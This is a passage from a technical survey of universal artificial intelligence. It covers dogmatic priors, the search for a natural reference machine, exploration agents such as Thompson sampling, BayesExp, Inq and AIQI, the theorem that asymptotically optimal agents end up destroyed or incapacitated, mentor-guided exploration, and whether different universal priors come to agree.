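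A dogmatic prior exists for every computable policy, but we can't infer from this how common such priors are. If a dogmatic prior requires a machine that singles out one policy and punishes all others, nobody would arrive at one by accident.

### The search for a natural machine

Leike and Hutter agree that their machines are unnatural and suggest that the results could guide the search for a natural one. But it is hard to define "natural" without relying on another machine already judged to be natural.

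One proposal is to accept a machine only if it and a reference machine can each simulate the other with few extra bits. The table gives upper bounds for the three bad machines.

| Prior | Extra bits the bad machine needs to simulate the good one | What a program must describe for the good machine to simulate the bad one |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | m (1,000 for a lifetime of 1,000 rounds) | the good machine and m |
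| Dogmatic | 7 for ε = 0.01 | the good machine, π and ε |
| Gödel | 0 | the good machine and the axioms of arithmetic |

The test works well against the indifference prior, at least for long lifetimes. It works badly against a dogmatic prior for a simple policy such as "always A", because such a policy takes few bits to describe and the two machines are therefore close in both directions. Leike and Hutter also object that the test only replaces one arbitrary choice with another, the choice of reference machine.

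Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, tried to do without a reference machine, using the idea that unnatural machines are hard to simulate. In his example, an ordinary universal machine gives a string of a million coin tosses a probability of about 2^(−1,000,000). A second machine prints this string if its first input bit is 0, and otherwise runs the rest of the input on the ordinary machine. This second machine is also universal, but it gives the string a probability of at least one half. It needs only one extra bit to simulate the ordinary machine, while the ordinary machine needs about a million extra bits to simulate it.

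To turn this into a measure, he imagined a random walk among universal machines. After a machine reads one random bit, its behaviour on the rest of the input defines another machine, and the walk moves there if that machine is universal. If the walk had stable long-run frequencies, each machine's frequency would be its natural probability, and we could average over all machines with these probabilities as weights. *Universal Intelligence* had cited an early version of this work as an attempt to make algorithmic probability objective.

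Müller proved that the walk has no such frequencies. He constructed an infinite chain of universal machines M₁, M₂, M₃, … The walk goes from Mᵢ to Mᵢ₊₁ after i bits, unless all i bits are 0, in which case it returns to an ordinary machine. The chance of continuing is 1 − 2^(−i), which approaches 1 so fast that a walk starting at M₁ stays on the chain forever with probability about 0.29. Müller compares the chain to a computer virus because each machine mostly simulates a slightly modified copy of itself.

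Stable frequencies do exist for some restricted sets of machines. In Müller's example, whenever a chosen word appears in the input, the machine restarts as one fixed universal machine. But someone has to choose the word and the fixed machine. Müller also proved that no restricted set is uniquely natural, because relabeling the outputs of all its machines in the same computable way gives another set with equally good properties.

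He argues from this that every similar attempt must fail. A string usually stands for something else, such as the state of a gas, and we can encode the same states as strings in many ways. Changing the code permutes the strings and alters their complexities, so a method for finding the natural machine would first have to find the natural code.

Müller's argument is strong evidence that no machine is uniquely natural, but it doesn't follow that all machines are equally reasonable. A designer can still reject a machine that reserves 99 per cent of its weight for punishing one arbitrary set of actions. The argument is a bigger problem for the hope of an invariance theorem. Relabelling changes complexities by at most a constant, which hardly matters for prediction, but constants as small as 7 bits can determine what AIXI does. Without an agreed criterion, the designer has to judge which small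 biases are harmless, and the agent's experience may never reveal a bad judgement.

Even if everyone agreed on a natural machine, AIXI would not learn to act well everywhere, because Orseau's result covers every universal prior. Such an agreement could only rule out the most extreme failures. Leike and Hutter's suggested remedy, making the agent explore more, does not require a natural machine.

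## Adding exploration to universal agents, and its cost (2011 to 2026)

The on-policy theorem covers the actions an agent actually takes, so an agent can correct its beliefs about an untried action by trying it. If the agent never entirely stops trying any course of action, it observes the consequences of each one, and the mixture's predictions converge on what the agent observes. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes added exploration as a way to ease AIXI's failures. Deciding how much to explore is hard because some rewards appear only after a long run of unusual actions. The agent has to explore for stretches about as long as its effective horizon, but the reward it loses by exploring has to become negligible.

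The simplest schedule, random actions at a falling rate, isn't enough in general. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) point out in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that an agent that explores with probability 1/t in round t may fail to learn about rare opportunities. If an action pays off only in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, the expected number of random trials in those rounds is at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2, even if the agent runs forever. Most of the agents below therefore use their beliefs to decide when and how to explore.

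### Optimistic agents

The agent that Sunehag and Hutter proposed in 2012 starts with a finite list of deterministic environments. It picks the environment and policy that together give the highest value and follows that policy until an observation contradicts the environment. It then deletes every environment that the observations rule out and picks again. In the earlier example, where A gives a reward of 0.6 and B leads to a reward of either 1 or 0 forever, this agent tries B at once, however improbable the reward of 1 is.

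Each contradiction removes at least one environment, so the contradictions eventually stop. From then on the agent earns exactly what its chosen environment promises. The true environment is still on the list, so this promise is at least as high as the best value attainable in the true environment. The agent therefore acts optimally even if it has settled on the wrong environment. With N environments, its shortfall exceeds ε in at most

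N ln(1/ε)/(1 − γ)

rounds. For ten environments, a discount factor of 0.9 and ε = 0.01, that is about 460 rounds.

When environments are random, the history may never rule out a wrong candidate completely, so a second version of the agent deletes a candidate when the probability it assigns to the history falls below a fraction z of the highest probability any candidate assigns. With N candidates, the chance of ever deleting the true environment is at most z(N − 1). For 11 candidates and z = 0.001, this chance is at most 1 per cent, so the agent eventually stays within any chosen distance of the optimum with probability at least 99 per cent. Sunehag and Hutter extend the result, under further conditions, to some infinite classes, such as Markov decision processes with a fixed number of states.

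Optimism doesn't help an agent choose actions if the agent considers every computable environment. After any history, and for every possible action, some computable environment fits that history and gives a reward of 1 forever after that action, so all actions look equally good to an optimistic agent.

### Knowledge-seeking agents and BayesExp

Orseau's knowledge-seeking agents ignore rewards and act only to learn. *AIXIjs* (2017) gives one reason to study them: they need no arbitrary reward signal, although what counts as knowledge still depends on the prior and the list of candidates. Learning is usually measured by information gain, the relative entropy between the agent's weights after and before an observation. When B is equally likely to be good or bad, trying it yields one bit, while trying A yields none.

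Another version seeks high-entropy observations, meaning ones that are hard to predict. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) notes that noise distracts this agent. If a third action tosses a fair coin, every toss has an entropy of one bit, so the agent may keep tossing forever. An agent that seeks information gain has no reason to toss the coin if all its candidates agree that it is fair. In deterministic computable environments, both versions are strongly asymptotically optimal when we measure value by entropy or information instead of reward.

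Tor Lattimore's BayesExp, from 2013, combines this kind of curiosity with AIXI. The agent compares the information it could expect to gain with a threshold that falls towards zero (*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, 2017). If the expected gain exceeds the threshold, the agent follows the information-seeking policy for one effective horizon. Otherwise it maximises expected reward.

The bursts become rare because the information the agent expects to gain over its lifetime is at most the entropy of its prior. If the prior has 50 bits of entropy, the agent expects at most 50 bursts with an expected gain of at least one bit each. The entropy must be finite, as it is when the weights are proportional to 2^(−(1+δ)K(ν)) for any δ > 0. Outside the bursts, the agent has little left to learn from any course of action, so its beliefs about all of them are nearly correct.

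BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, including random ones, if the effective horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age. This condition excludes the schedule described earlier, under which no deterministic policy is weakly optimal.

### Thompson sampling

In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) studied an agent that explores as a side effect of how it chooses its policy. It draws an environment at random according to the current weights, follows the optimal policy for that environment for one effective horizon, and then draws again. William Thompson proposed the method in 1933 for what we now call bandit problems.

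They prove that the expected shortfall goes to zero in every environment of any countable class that contains the true one. To see why, let μ be the true environment and ρ another candidate that keeps some weight. Write π_μ and π_ρ for their optimal policies. After a long enough history,

V(π_μ, μ) ≈ V(π_μ, ρ) ≤ V(π_ρ, ρ) ≈ V(π_ρ, μ).

The agent keeps drawing both environments and so keeps following both policies. ρ can therefore keep its weight only if it predicts the results of both policies about as well as μ does, which gives the two approximate equalities. The inequality holds because π_ρ is the best policy in ρ. So the policy the agent follows after drawing ρ is nearly optimal in μ too.

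This also explains how the agent can escape a dogmatic prior. With ε = 0.01, the environment that punishes disobedience keeps about 99 per cent of the weight while the agent obeys. But the agent draws a different environment about one time in a hundred, and eventually one of these draws leads it to disobey. If no punishment follows, the punishing environment loses all its weight.

The guarantee, called optimality in mean, allows infinitely many bad mistakes as long as their probability goes to zero. It neither implies weak asymptotic optimality nor follows from it. Leike and colleagues left open whether Thompson sampling is weakly asymptotically optimal, although later papers, including those by Cohen and colleagues, say that it is.

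The agent is not strongly optimal. In a counterexample developed with Stuart Armstrong, one action always gives a reward of 1/2, and the alternative is a trip of at least two steps with no reward along the way. The trip never leads to a reward in the true environment, but for every k there is a candidate environment in which it does after round k. The agent can never rule out all of these candidates, so it makes the trip infinitely often. Halfway through, it would do better to turn back, but it follows its plan to the end. With a discount factor of 0.9, it loses at least 0.045 each time by doing so.

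Regret is how much less total undiscounted reward an agent collects than the best policy would have expected to collect from the start. In general no agent can keep regret low, because one early mistake may be permanent. Leike and colleagues therefore assume that the environment is recoverable, which means that an agent that behaves as badly as possible for t − 1 rounds and then switches to the optimal policy can expect nearly the same value from there on as one that was optimal throughout, and the difference vanishes as t grows. In such environments, Thompson sampling's average regret per round goes to zero if the discount weights are positive and decreasing and the horizon grows more slowly than t.

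Recoverability is a very strong assumption under geometric discounting. If returning to a good state always takes ten rounds, a discount factor of 0.9 makes the loss equally serious at every age. A schedule with weights e^(−√t)/√t avoids this. Its horizon, the number of upcoming rounds that hold 99 per cent of the remaining weight, is about 940 at round 10,000 and 9,200 at round one million. A ten-round delay therefore matters less and less, although the horizon shrinks as a share of the agent's age.

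Thompson sampling can also be wasteful. Suppose that one of 1,001 slot machines pays 0.95, one of the others pays 1, and the rest pay nothing. A Bayesian agent with a discount factor of 0.9 keeps playing the machine that pays 0.95. An agent that uses Thompson sampling tries about 500 machines on average before it finds the best one, earning nothing until then.

### The inquisitive agent

Cohen and colleagues designed their 2019 agent, Inq, to avoid committing itself to long explorations. For every length m, Inq works out the m-step expedition with the highest expected information gain. In each round it considers starting such an expedition or continuing one that it could have begun up to m − 1 rounds earlier. It takes the corresponding action with probability

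min{ 1/(m²(m + 1)), η × expected information gain },

where η is a positive constant. With the remaining probability, it maximises expected reward. For each m there are at most m possible starting points, so the upper limits add up to at most Σ 1/(m(m + 1)) = 1.

Inq makes a new random choice in every round, so it completes a three-step expedition only if it chooses correctly three times in a row. Each correct choice has probability at most 1/36, so the chance of completing the expedition this way is at most 1 in 46,656. This is inefficient, but if an agent always finished its long expeditions, its value would drop infinitely often, as happens with Thompson sampling.

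Inq's prior also has finite entropy, so the probability of exploring goes to zero. This probability depends on the most informative expeditions, so even those must eventually yield almost no new information. Inq's predictions for every course of action over any fixed number of rounds therefore converge to the true probabilities. If the horizon is bounded, later rewards hardly matter, and Inq's value converges to the optimum with probability 1 in every computable environment.

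The impossibility result of 2011 does not apply to Inq, because Inq chooses at random. Cohen and colleagues suspect that no agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly optimal, because the horizon may grow faster than the agent can learn about distant consequences. Inq is incomputable, as every strongly optimal policy for this class must be. Leike constructed a weakly optimal agent that, unlike AIXI, is limit-computable.

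### AIQI and the repair of Self-AIXI

All these agents rely on explicit models of the environment. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) introduces AIQI, an agent that instead predicts its own future rewards directly. For each possible action, it uses a Bayesian mixture to predict the discounted reward over the next H rounds, rounded down to a multiple of 1/M. It usually takes the action with the highest prediction, but with a fixed probability τ it chooses an action at random.

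The reward total for a round is known only H rounds later, so AIQI can't add every total to its history as it goes. It therefore uses N separate predictors, with N at least H, and each one receives the totals from every Nth round.

Kim and Lee prove that, for any chosen ε, there are settings with which AIQI's shortfall eventually stays at or below ε, up to a vanishing error, with probability 1. For ε = 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9, their theorem allows τ = 0.001, M = 1,000, H = 66 and N = 104. The proof also requires a grain of truth, meaning that the predictors must include the true distribution of AIQI's rewards. That distribution depends on AIQI's own behaviour, and reflective oracles again provide a suitable class.

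A fixed exploration rate avoids the problem with rare opportunities, because the agent tries every action infinitely often even in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. But AIQI then never stops making random mistakes, so it is guaranteed to be only near-optimal. Learning may also be extremely slow. With two actions and τ = 0.001, the guaranteed chance of trying a particular sequence of five actions from a given round is only about 3 in 10¹⁷.

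Kim and Lee apply the same method to Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023. Self-AIXI predicts its own future behaviour instead of planning all its later actions, then takes the action with the highest estimated value. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) reports that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI's value under suitable assumptions, but still has to explore enough. Kim and Lee object that the original proof of asymptotic optimality relies on unjustified assumptions, an observation they credit to Cole Wyeth. Self-AIXI's estimates are guaranteed to become accurate only for the behaviour it follows, but it also needs accurate estimates of the alternatives to choose between them. Kim and Lee solve this problem by adding random actions at a fixed rate, which again gives near-optimality.

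### Exploring against one's own judgement

An agent with an asymptotic guarantee has to keep exploring even when it expects exploration to reduce its reward. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 1/2. The other gives 0 until some unknown round and 1 from then on, and the agent thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the rewards of 1 never start. With a discount factor of 0.9, a trial at the beginning is worth about 0.59, more than the 0.5 from never trying. After a failed trial in round 100, one more trial is worth less than 0.46, so the Bayesian agent stops trying. An agent that must succeed in every such environment has to keep trying, because the rewards of 1 might start at any time.

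A failed trial in this example loses the agent only one reward, but the same requirement applies when failure is permanent. Leike and colleagues observe that an asymptotically optimal agent must explore every trap in case it hides a treasure. An agent caught in a permanent trap counts as optimal, so even one that destroys itself in the first round meets the strong standard.

### Destroyed or incapacitated

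Cohen and colleagues turn this concern into a theorem. They assume that the agent's value in the true environment does not come arbitrarily close to the maximum of 1, and first show that a strongly optimal agent must try everything. Suppose an agent reaches the edge of a cliff infinitely often but jumps only finitely many times. Some computable environment matches the true one until the agent's next jump, then gives a reward of 1 forever. The agent sees the same data in both environments, so it never makes that jump. In the second environment, its value therefore falls below the optimum by at least a fixed amount at infinitely many visits to the edge, which contradicts strong optimality. Induction on length extends the argument to every computable plan with a fixed number of steps.

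Suppose that, in some recognisable situation that keeps recurring, a computable plan has at least a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent. The agent's chance of surviving is at most about 37 per cent after 100 separate attempts and 0.004 per cent after 1,000. So, with probability 1, either the agent is eventually destroyed or such opportunities stop arising. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world normally has some way to destroy itself.

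For weakly optimal agents, the theorem covers only dangers that remain available in a positive share of rounds. Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq try everything in the sense the theorem requires, even without the assumption about the agent's value. The survival argument also applies to AIQI, because its random actions always give every short plan a fixed minimum chance of being tried.

The word "incapacitated" is questionable. If engineers permanently fenced off every cliff, the agent would count as incapacitated under the theorem, though most people would call it safe. Cohen and colleagues accept that the word does not suit a chess program that cannot destroy itself. The theorem also does not establish how soon the destruction would come. But it shows that the guarantee requires the dangerous behaviour, so a cleverer exploration schedule could not remove the danger while keeping the guarantee.

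### Prior knowledge or a trusted adviser

An agent that has never jumped off a cliff cannot tell from its data whether the danger is real or imaginary, like the punishment in a dogmatic prior. Exploration would correct the agent's belief if the danger were imaginary but kill the agent if it were real, so the agent needs another source of information to avoid only the real dangers.

One source is prior knowledge. Much research on reinforcement learning assumes that the agent can recover from every mistake. Exploration is safe if this is true, but Cohen and colleagues warn that algorithms built on the assumption may fail catastrophically if it is false. They draw an analogy to parents, who try to arrange a child's surroundings so that a mistake may break an arm but not a neck, until the child knows enough to judge which risks to avoid.

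Their own agent, Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor, who may be human. The more information Mentee expects to gain from letting the mentor act, the more likely it is to hand over control. When it keeps control, it maximises expected reward. If its horizon is bounded and its candidates include both the true environment and the mentor's policy, the probability of handing over control goes to zero, and Mentee's value eventually matches or exceeds that of the mentor's policy, up to a vanishing error. The proof uses the on-policy idea again. When the mentor acts, the consequences of the mentor's policy become part of the observed history, so Mentee learns that policy's value and would switch to it if its own were worse.

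Cohen and colleagues tested an approximate version of Mentee on a 10-by-10 grid in which each cell had a 20 per cent chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward than Thompson sampling, BayesExp, Inq and its own mentor, and it handed control to the mentor in about 7 per cent of rounds.

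When Mentee explores, it is only as safe as its mentor, and it may still enter a trap while pursuing reward if it generalises badly from what it has seen. Vanessa Kosoy designed a stricter agent for fully observable environments with finitely many states. It takes an action in a state only after it has seen the mentor take that action there. Its total regret is finite if the mentor always has some chance of choosing the best action. This approach does not work in general environments, because the same state may never occur twice. For these environments, every guarantee Cohen and colleagues know of that is stronger than matching the mentor also leads to destruction or incapacitation.

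## Whether different universal priors come to agree (2016 to 2026)

Two forecasters who both follow Solomonoff's method can start with different forecasts, because every universal machine has its own universal prior. If the data come from a computable source, enough data removes the difference between any two universal priors' forecasts. But no amount of data is guaranteed to remove it across all universal priors at once, or to remove differences in agents' beliefs about actions they never take.

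### Two priors and one source

Let M₁ and M₂ be universal priors and let μ be a computable source. With μ-probability 1, the forecasts of both priors converge to μ's and therefore to each other. We can also bound their total disagreement. Suppose that μ has a complexity of 200 bits on one machine and 207 bits on the other. Leaving out machine-dependent constants, Solomonoff's theorem limits the expected sum of squared errors in the probability of a 1 to 69.3 for M₁ and 71.7 for M₂. By the triangle inequality, the expected sum of squared differences between the two priors' forecasts is at most (√69.3 + √71.7)², or about 282. The expected number of rounds in which they differ by more than 0.1 is therefore at most about 28,200, however long the sequence.

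For plain mixtures over the computable measures, we can state an agreement result without mentioning a source. Whatever its weights, such a mixture gives an event probability zero only if every computable measure does. Any two of these mixtures therefore give probability zero to the same events, so by Blackwell and Dubins's theorem, someone who holds either one is certain that they will merge strongly. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) makes the same claim for normalised universal priors, arguing that universal priors dominate one another. But normalising can raise the probabilities of some histories by much larger factors than others, so the normalised priors may not dominate one another, and the claim needs a further argument.

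Agreement with probability 1 allows exceptions. Sterkenburg reports that every pair of universal priors has sequences on which their predictions do not converge to each other, which is slightly too strong if taken literally. If we halve M's probability for every sequence that starts with a 1, we get another universal prior, whose forecasts equal M's from the second symbol onwards.

However, for every universal mixture M there is another universal mixture M′ whose forecasts do not converge to M's on some sequence. Let M′ be half M and half fair coin, and let α be the random sequence that Hutter and Muchnik construct from M. M never assigns an initial segment of α more probability than the coin does, so the coin always has at least half of the weight in M′. The forecast of M′ therefore lies at least halfway from M's forecast to one half. Lattimore and Hutter proved that M's forecasts on α do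 not converge to one half, so the difference between the forecasts of M and M′ does not converge to zero. The set of sequences on which this happens has probability zero under every computable source.

Two universal priors can also differ greatly before they agree. Sterkenburg notes that for any sequence, we can find two machines whose priors give it probabilities in any ratio. If we fix the machines first, the geometric means of their per-symbol probabilities converge. If the two priors' probabilities for the whole sequence differ by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, these means differ by a factor of 2 after 100 symbols and by 0.7 per cent after 10,000.

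### The set of all universal priors

If we fix two priors and then collect data, they come to agree. If we collect the data first, we can always find a universal prior with a very different forecast. Suppose the history x is a million 0s, and let ρ be the deterministic source that prints x, then a 1, then 0s for ever. By the mixing lemma,

M′ = 0.01M + 0.99ρ

is a universal prior. It gives x followed by a 1 a probability of at least 0.99, and it gives x a probability of at most 1. After x, its probability for a 1 is therefore at least 0.99. With a smaller share for M, we can bring this probability as close to 1 as we like, and the same construction works for any history and any next symbol.

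The forecasts of all universal priors for the next symbol together fill the whole interval between 0 and 1, both before any data arrive and after any number of symbols, whatever those symbols are. Each prior eventually predicts well. For example, if another 0 follows x, ρ loses all its weight and M′ gives the same forecasts as M from then on. But for every later round, the set contains another prior whose bad forecast is still to come.

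Neth connects this problem with the philosopher Nelson Goodman's 1955 "new riddle of induction". Goodman called an emerald grue if it is green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed. All the green emeralds seen so far are also grue, so the data fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. A preference for simpler hypotheses favours green only on some universal machines, because on others grue has the shorter program. Convergence in the limit does not help someone who has to predict the colour of the next emerald.

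### Sets that do narrow

In 1990 the statistician Mark Schervish and the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld studied when a whole set of probability measures merges uniformly, which means that the largest disagreement in the set goes to zero. Stewart and Nielsen explain one of Schervish and Seidenfeld's results in *Another Approach to Consensus and Maximally Informed Opinions with Increasing Evidence*. If finitely many measures agree on which events have probability zero, then the set containing those measures and all their weighted averages merges uniformly with probability 1.

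The proof uses the fact that conditioning a weighted average on the data gives a weighted average of the conditioned measures, with new weights. Two such averages are never further apart than the two most distant conditioned measures. Three measures form three pairs, and Blackwell and Dubins's theorem applies to each. Once the disagreement within each pair is small, so are the disagreements among all the infinitely many averages.

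The finiteness condition is hard to drop. Roughly speaking, a set is compact if, for any chosen distance, every member lies within that distance of one of a finite number of members. Schervish and Seidenfeld showed that compact sets may fail to merge uniformly, although weaker kinds of merging still hold. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (1999) point out in *An Approach to Consensus and Certainty with Increasing Evidence* that the extent of the consensus depends on which notion of closeness makes the set compact.

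The set of all universal priors is not compact in the distance that Blackwell and Dubins use. For each coin with a rational bias, the set contains a prior within 0.01 of that coin. Coins with different biases are at distance 1 from each other, so no finite number of priors can be close to all the others.

A natural remedy is to accept only machines near a reference machine. Suppose each accepted machine can simulate the reference machine after reading a suitable string of at most c bits. Its prior then gives every sequence at least 2^(−c) times the probability that the reference prior gives it. By dominance, the expected sum of squared errors is at most

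(K(μ) + c) ln 2

for every member of the set, where K(μ) is the complexity of the source on the reference machine. For a source of 200 bits, the bound is 139 for the reference prior, 143.5 for c = 7 and 208 for c = 100.

This limits every member's total error, but the range of the members' predictions never narrows. For every history, the set contains a machine that reads seven bits, behaves like the reference machine if they are all 0, and otherwise prints that history followed by the wrong next symbol. After that history, the machine's prior gives the wrong symbol a probability of at least 127/128. In every round, some member therefore gives the wrong symbol at least this probability, although no single member does so in many rounds.

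The outcome changes under the two-way test described earlier, which also requires the reference machine to simulate each member after reading at most c bits. The set is then finite, because each string determines one machine and there are only 2^(c+1) − 1 strings of at most c bits. The test excludes machines built around a long, arbitrary history, because the reference machine would need too many bits to describe that history. Under any computable source, the normalised priors of the remaining machines all merge with the source, so the largest disagreement among them goes to zero with probability 1. By Schervish and Seidenfeld's argument, the same is true of all their weighted averages.

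### Missing probability as a set of probabilities

A single universal prior can also represent a set of forecasts, because it is a semimeasure. For an agent, researchers have often interpreted the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) proposes interpreting it as ignorance. The semimeasure then represents all the probability measures that give every event at least as much probability as the semimeasure does. Together, these measures cover every way of distributing the missing probability among the continuations.

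The toy machine described earlier gives 1 a probability of 3/4, 10 a probability of 3/8 and 11 a probability of 1/8, which leaves 1/4 missing. The probability that a 0 follows the initial 1 is 1/2 if the missing quarter all goes to sequences that begin with 11, and 5/6 if it all goes to sequences that begin with 10. Normalising gives 3/4, which is one value in this range.

Conditioning each measure in the set on the data need not narrow the set either. Suppose the toy machine's output alternates, 101010…, for a million symbols. One measure in the set gives the missing quarter to a sequence that alternates for exactly a million symbols and then breaks the pattern, so it gives a break at that point a probability of exactly 1/2. Every measure in the set gives endless alternation a probability of at least 1/4, so each eventually predicts the pattern well, but for every round some measure gives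 a break in that round a probability of 1/2.

To make decisions with such a set, Wyeth and Hutter use a Choquet integral, which here equals the lowest expected utility under any measure in the set. If rewards are never negative and can be 0, the worst continuation is a reward of 0 forever, so the integral gives AIXI's usual value, which treats missing probability as the probability of death.

The two interpretations can lead to different choices when 0 is not a possible reward. In Wyeth and Hutter's example, action 1 always pays 1. Each time action 2 is chosen, it pays 2 with probability 1/2, and otherwise the environment stops producing percepts. The discount weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always choosing action 1 is worth 1. Always choosing action 2 is worth 2/3 if stopping means death. If stopping means ignorance, it is worth 4/3, because the worst continuation still pays 1 in every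 round.

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to match an agent's chance of death. Their alternative also has a computational advantage, because under suitable conditions a program can approximate the resulting values from below. But they concede that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst.

### Agreement about everything except an untried action

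Two universal priors for an agent can agree perfectly about all the data and still disagree almost completely about what to do. One example uses a universal mixture ξ and two environments that behave exactly like ξ as long as the agent chooses action A. After the first B, one environment gives a reward of 0 forever and the other gives a reward of 1 forever. The first prior puts weight 0.99 on the environment that gives 0 and 0.01 on ξ, much like a dogmatic prior for "always A". The second puts 0.99 on the environment that gives 1 and 0.01 on ξ. Both priors are universal by the mixing lemma.

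Two observers with these priors who watch an agent choose A again and again make identical forecasts from the first round, and none of their weights ever changes. Yet even after a million rounds, the value of B is still at most 0.01 for the first observer and at least 0.99 for the second. A single choice of B would help, because its reward must contradict at least one of the special environments. But an AIXI agent with the first prior will not try B as long as it expects more than 0.01 from A.

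This is consistent with Blackwell and Dubins's theorem, which concerns events that can occur under the agent's policy. Under the policy "always A", the observers agree completely about such events. The two-way test does not solve the problem either, because a moderate c lets in both priors. The range of forecasts about the observed path then narrows, but the range of values for B does not.

### Neth's dilemma

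The universal priors in these results are incomputable. Neth argues that this undermines supporters' defense of Solomonoff's method, because computable approximations need not agree with each other. Supporters answer the objection that the prior depends on the machine by saying that all universal priors eventually agree, but they answer the objection that nobody can compute the prior by pointing to computable approximations.

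By Putnam's construction, every computable probability measure p gives probability zero to some computable sequence. Another computable measure p′ may give that sequence positive probability. Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart proved in 2018 that a forecaster who uses p′ must then give positive probability to polarisation with a forecaster who uses p, meaning that their disagreement dₙ goes to 1 although both see the same data.

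For example, let p be a fair coin. If ties go to 0, Putnam's construction produces an endless sequence of 0s. Let p′ be an equal mixture of the fair coin and a source that prints only 0s. After ten 0s, the probability that only 0s will follow is about 0.999 under p′ and zero under p. Before seeing any data, someone who starts with p′ gives the endless sequence of 0s a probability of one half.

Forecasters may have different approximations because they chose different machines or put different limits on the same machine. If we accepted only approximations that agree on which events have probability zero, they would all give probability zero to some particular computable sequence, but M was supposed to be able to learn every computable sequence.

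Neth considers the reply that an approximation is only a tool for calculating and that the forecaster's real prior is still M. But a physical agent can probably represent and act on only a computable prior. A forecaster could also improve the approximation in every round, since a program can print guesses that converge to M's forecasts. Sterkenburg answers that the forecaster must at some point stop waiting and use the current guess. If a program decides when to stop, the whole method is computable, and Putnam's argument applies to it. If no program can decide, the method still depends on something incomputable.

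Neth's argument shows only that approximations are not guaranteed to agree. Two approximations that both learn the actual source will agree on its data. The dilemma affects those who want a guarantee of agreement while assuming only that the source is computable. As Neth points out, it poses no new problem for subjective Bayesians, who accept that a prior expresses personal assumptions.

### Simplicity and the gold standard

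If data cannot always settle the choice between priors, we might prefer one that favours simple hypotheses. Sterkenburg (2016) examined a well-known argument for this preference. Solomonoff's method gives more probability to simpler continuations of the data, and Solomonoff proved that the method is reliable, so a preference for simplicity seems to lead to the truth.

Sterkenburg restates the argument in Bayesian terms and finds that it does not justify Occam's razor. The reliability of Solomonoff's method depends on the assumption that the source is effective, meaning that programs can compute or approximate it, and not on a bias towards simple sources. In Sterkenburg's view, the supposed preference for simplicity is really this assumption.

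His 2026 paper adds that every predictor favours simplicity in some sense. A predictor p corresponds to a code in which a sequence x takes about log₂(1/p(x)) bits, so the sequences to which it gives high probability are the ones with short descriptions in that code. Someone who expects grue emeralds can use a code in which grue is simple. Advice to prefer simple hypotheses therefore has little content until we specify the code.

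Solomonoff suggested in 1997 that his prior could serve as a gold standard, an ideal that practical methods can approach but never reach. Sterkenburg doubts that this usefully describes the progress of machine learning. For any computable method, we can choose a universal machine and finite limits under which the method counts as an approximation of M, so the description would fit whatever methods researchers had developed.

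He also thinks the gold standard gives researchers little practical guidance. They cannot use it to decide which of the infinitely many universal priors to approximate, or which approximations will work well in the short run. Every computable approximation also loses universal reliability, the property that made M attractive. He argues that the only advice left is to consider as many hypotheses as possible. He thinks it is more useful to study the assumptions that each learning method makes and the kinds of data they suit.

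### The defence of the ideal

Rathmanner and Hutter are far more optimistic and suggest that Solomonoff has solved the problem of formalising optimal induction. Hutter accepts that forecasts from short sequences can be arbitrary, but he recommends giving the predictor all our scientific knowledge first. The data then form a very long sequence, and the choice among reasonable machines should matter much less. This defence depends on which machines count as reasonable. It is plausible if they are few and we choose them before looking at the data. It cannot work for all universal machines, because the mixing lemma implies that, for any body of knowledge, some universal prior goes wrong immediately afterwards.

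Hutter also compares M with other standard priors. If we record only whether objects are black, and spread the starting weight evenly over the possible shares of black objects, the first object is black with probability 1/2. If we record black, white and coloured objects and again spread the weight evenly, the probability drops to 1/3. Such a simple regrouping changes the universal prior's weights by at most a constant factor. M can also confirm general laws. However many black ravens we have seen, Laplace's rule gives probability zero to the hypothesis that all of an endless series will be black, while M's probability for it approaches 1 as we see more of them. These are advantages over evenly spread weights, but critics can still ask how large the constant factor is.

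*Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) offers a more practical defence. The team at Google DeepMind, which included Hutter, trained neural networks on the outputs of random programs. They limited the programs' length, running time and output, and proved that the resulting computable prior converges to M as the limits grow. A network that predicts these outputs as well as possible would therefore approach the normalised M. This assumes that the network can represent the right forecasts and that training finds them, which the team calls unrealistic.

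They treat the choice of prior as a design decision. Like Sterkenburg, they prove that programs drawn from another computable distribution also yield a universal prior, provided that the distribution gives every finite opening of a program a positive probability that shrinks to zero as the opening grows. A designer can therefore favour programs that resemble human tasks without losing universality. In their own programming language, a better distribution made interesting programs 137 times as common.

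In the experiments, programs ran for up to 1,000 steps and printed up to 256 symbols. Larger networks predicted better, and all the networks beat a loose benchmark based on the lengths of the programs that produced the data. Transformers trained on these outputs also did slightly better on 15 algorithmic tasks, such as reversing strings. In a separate test, the team trained networks on random sources for which a program can compute the best Bayesian forecasts, and the largest Transformer matched those forecasts. But the Transformers did not perform as well on sequences of 1,024 symbols.

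Grau-Moya and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee universality. Their results show that the ideal can suggest useful training data, but do not answer Sterkenburg's objection, because a designer who biases the programs towards human tasks is choosing assumptions, as Sterkenburg recommends.

### How much an approximation can lose

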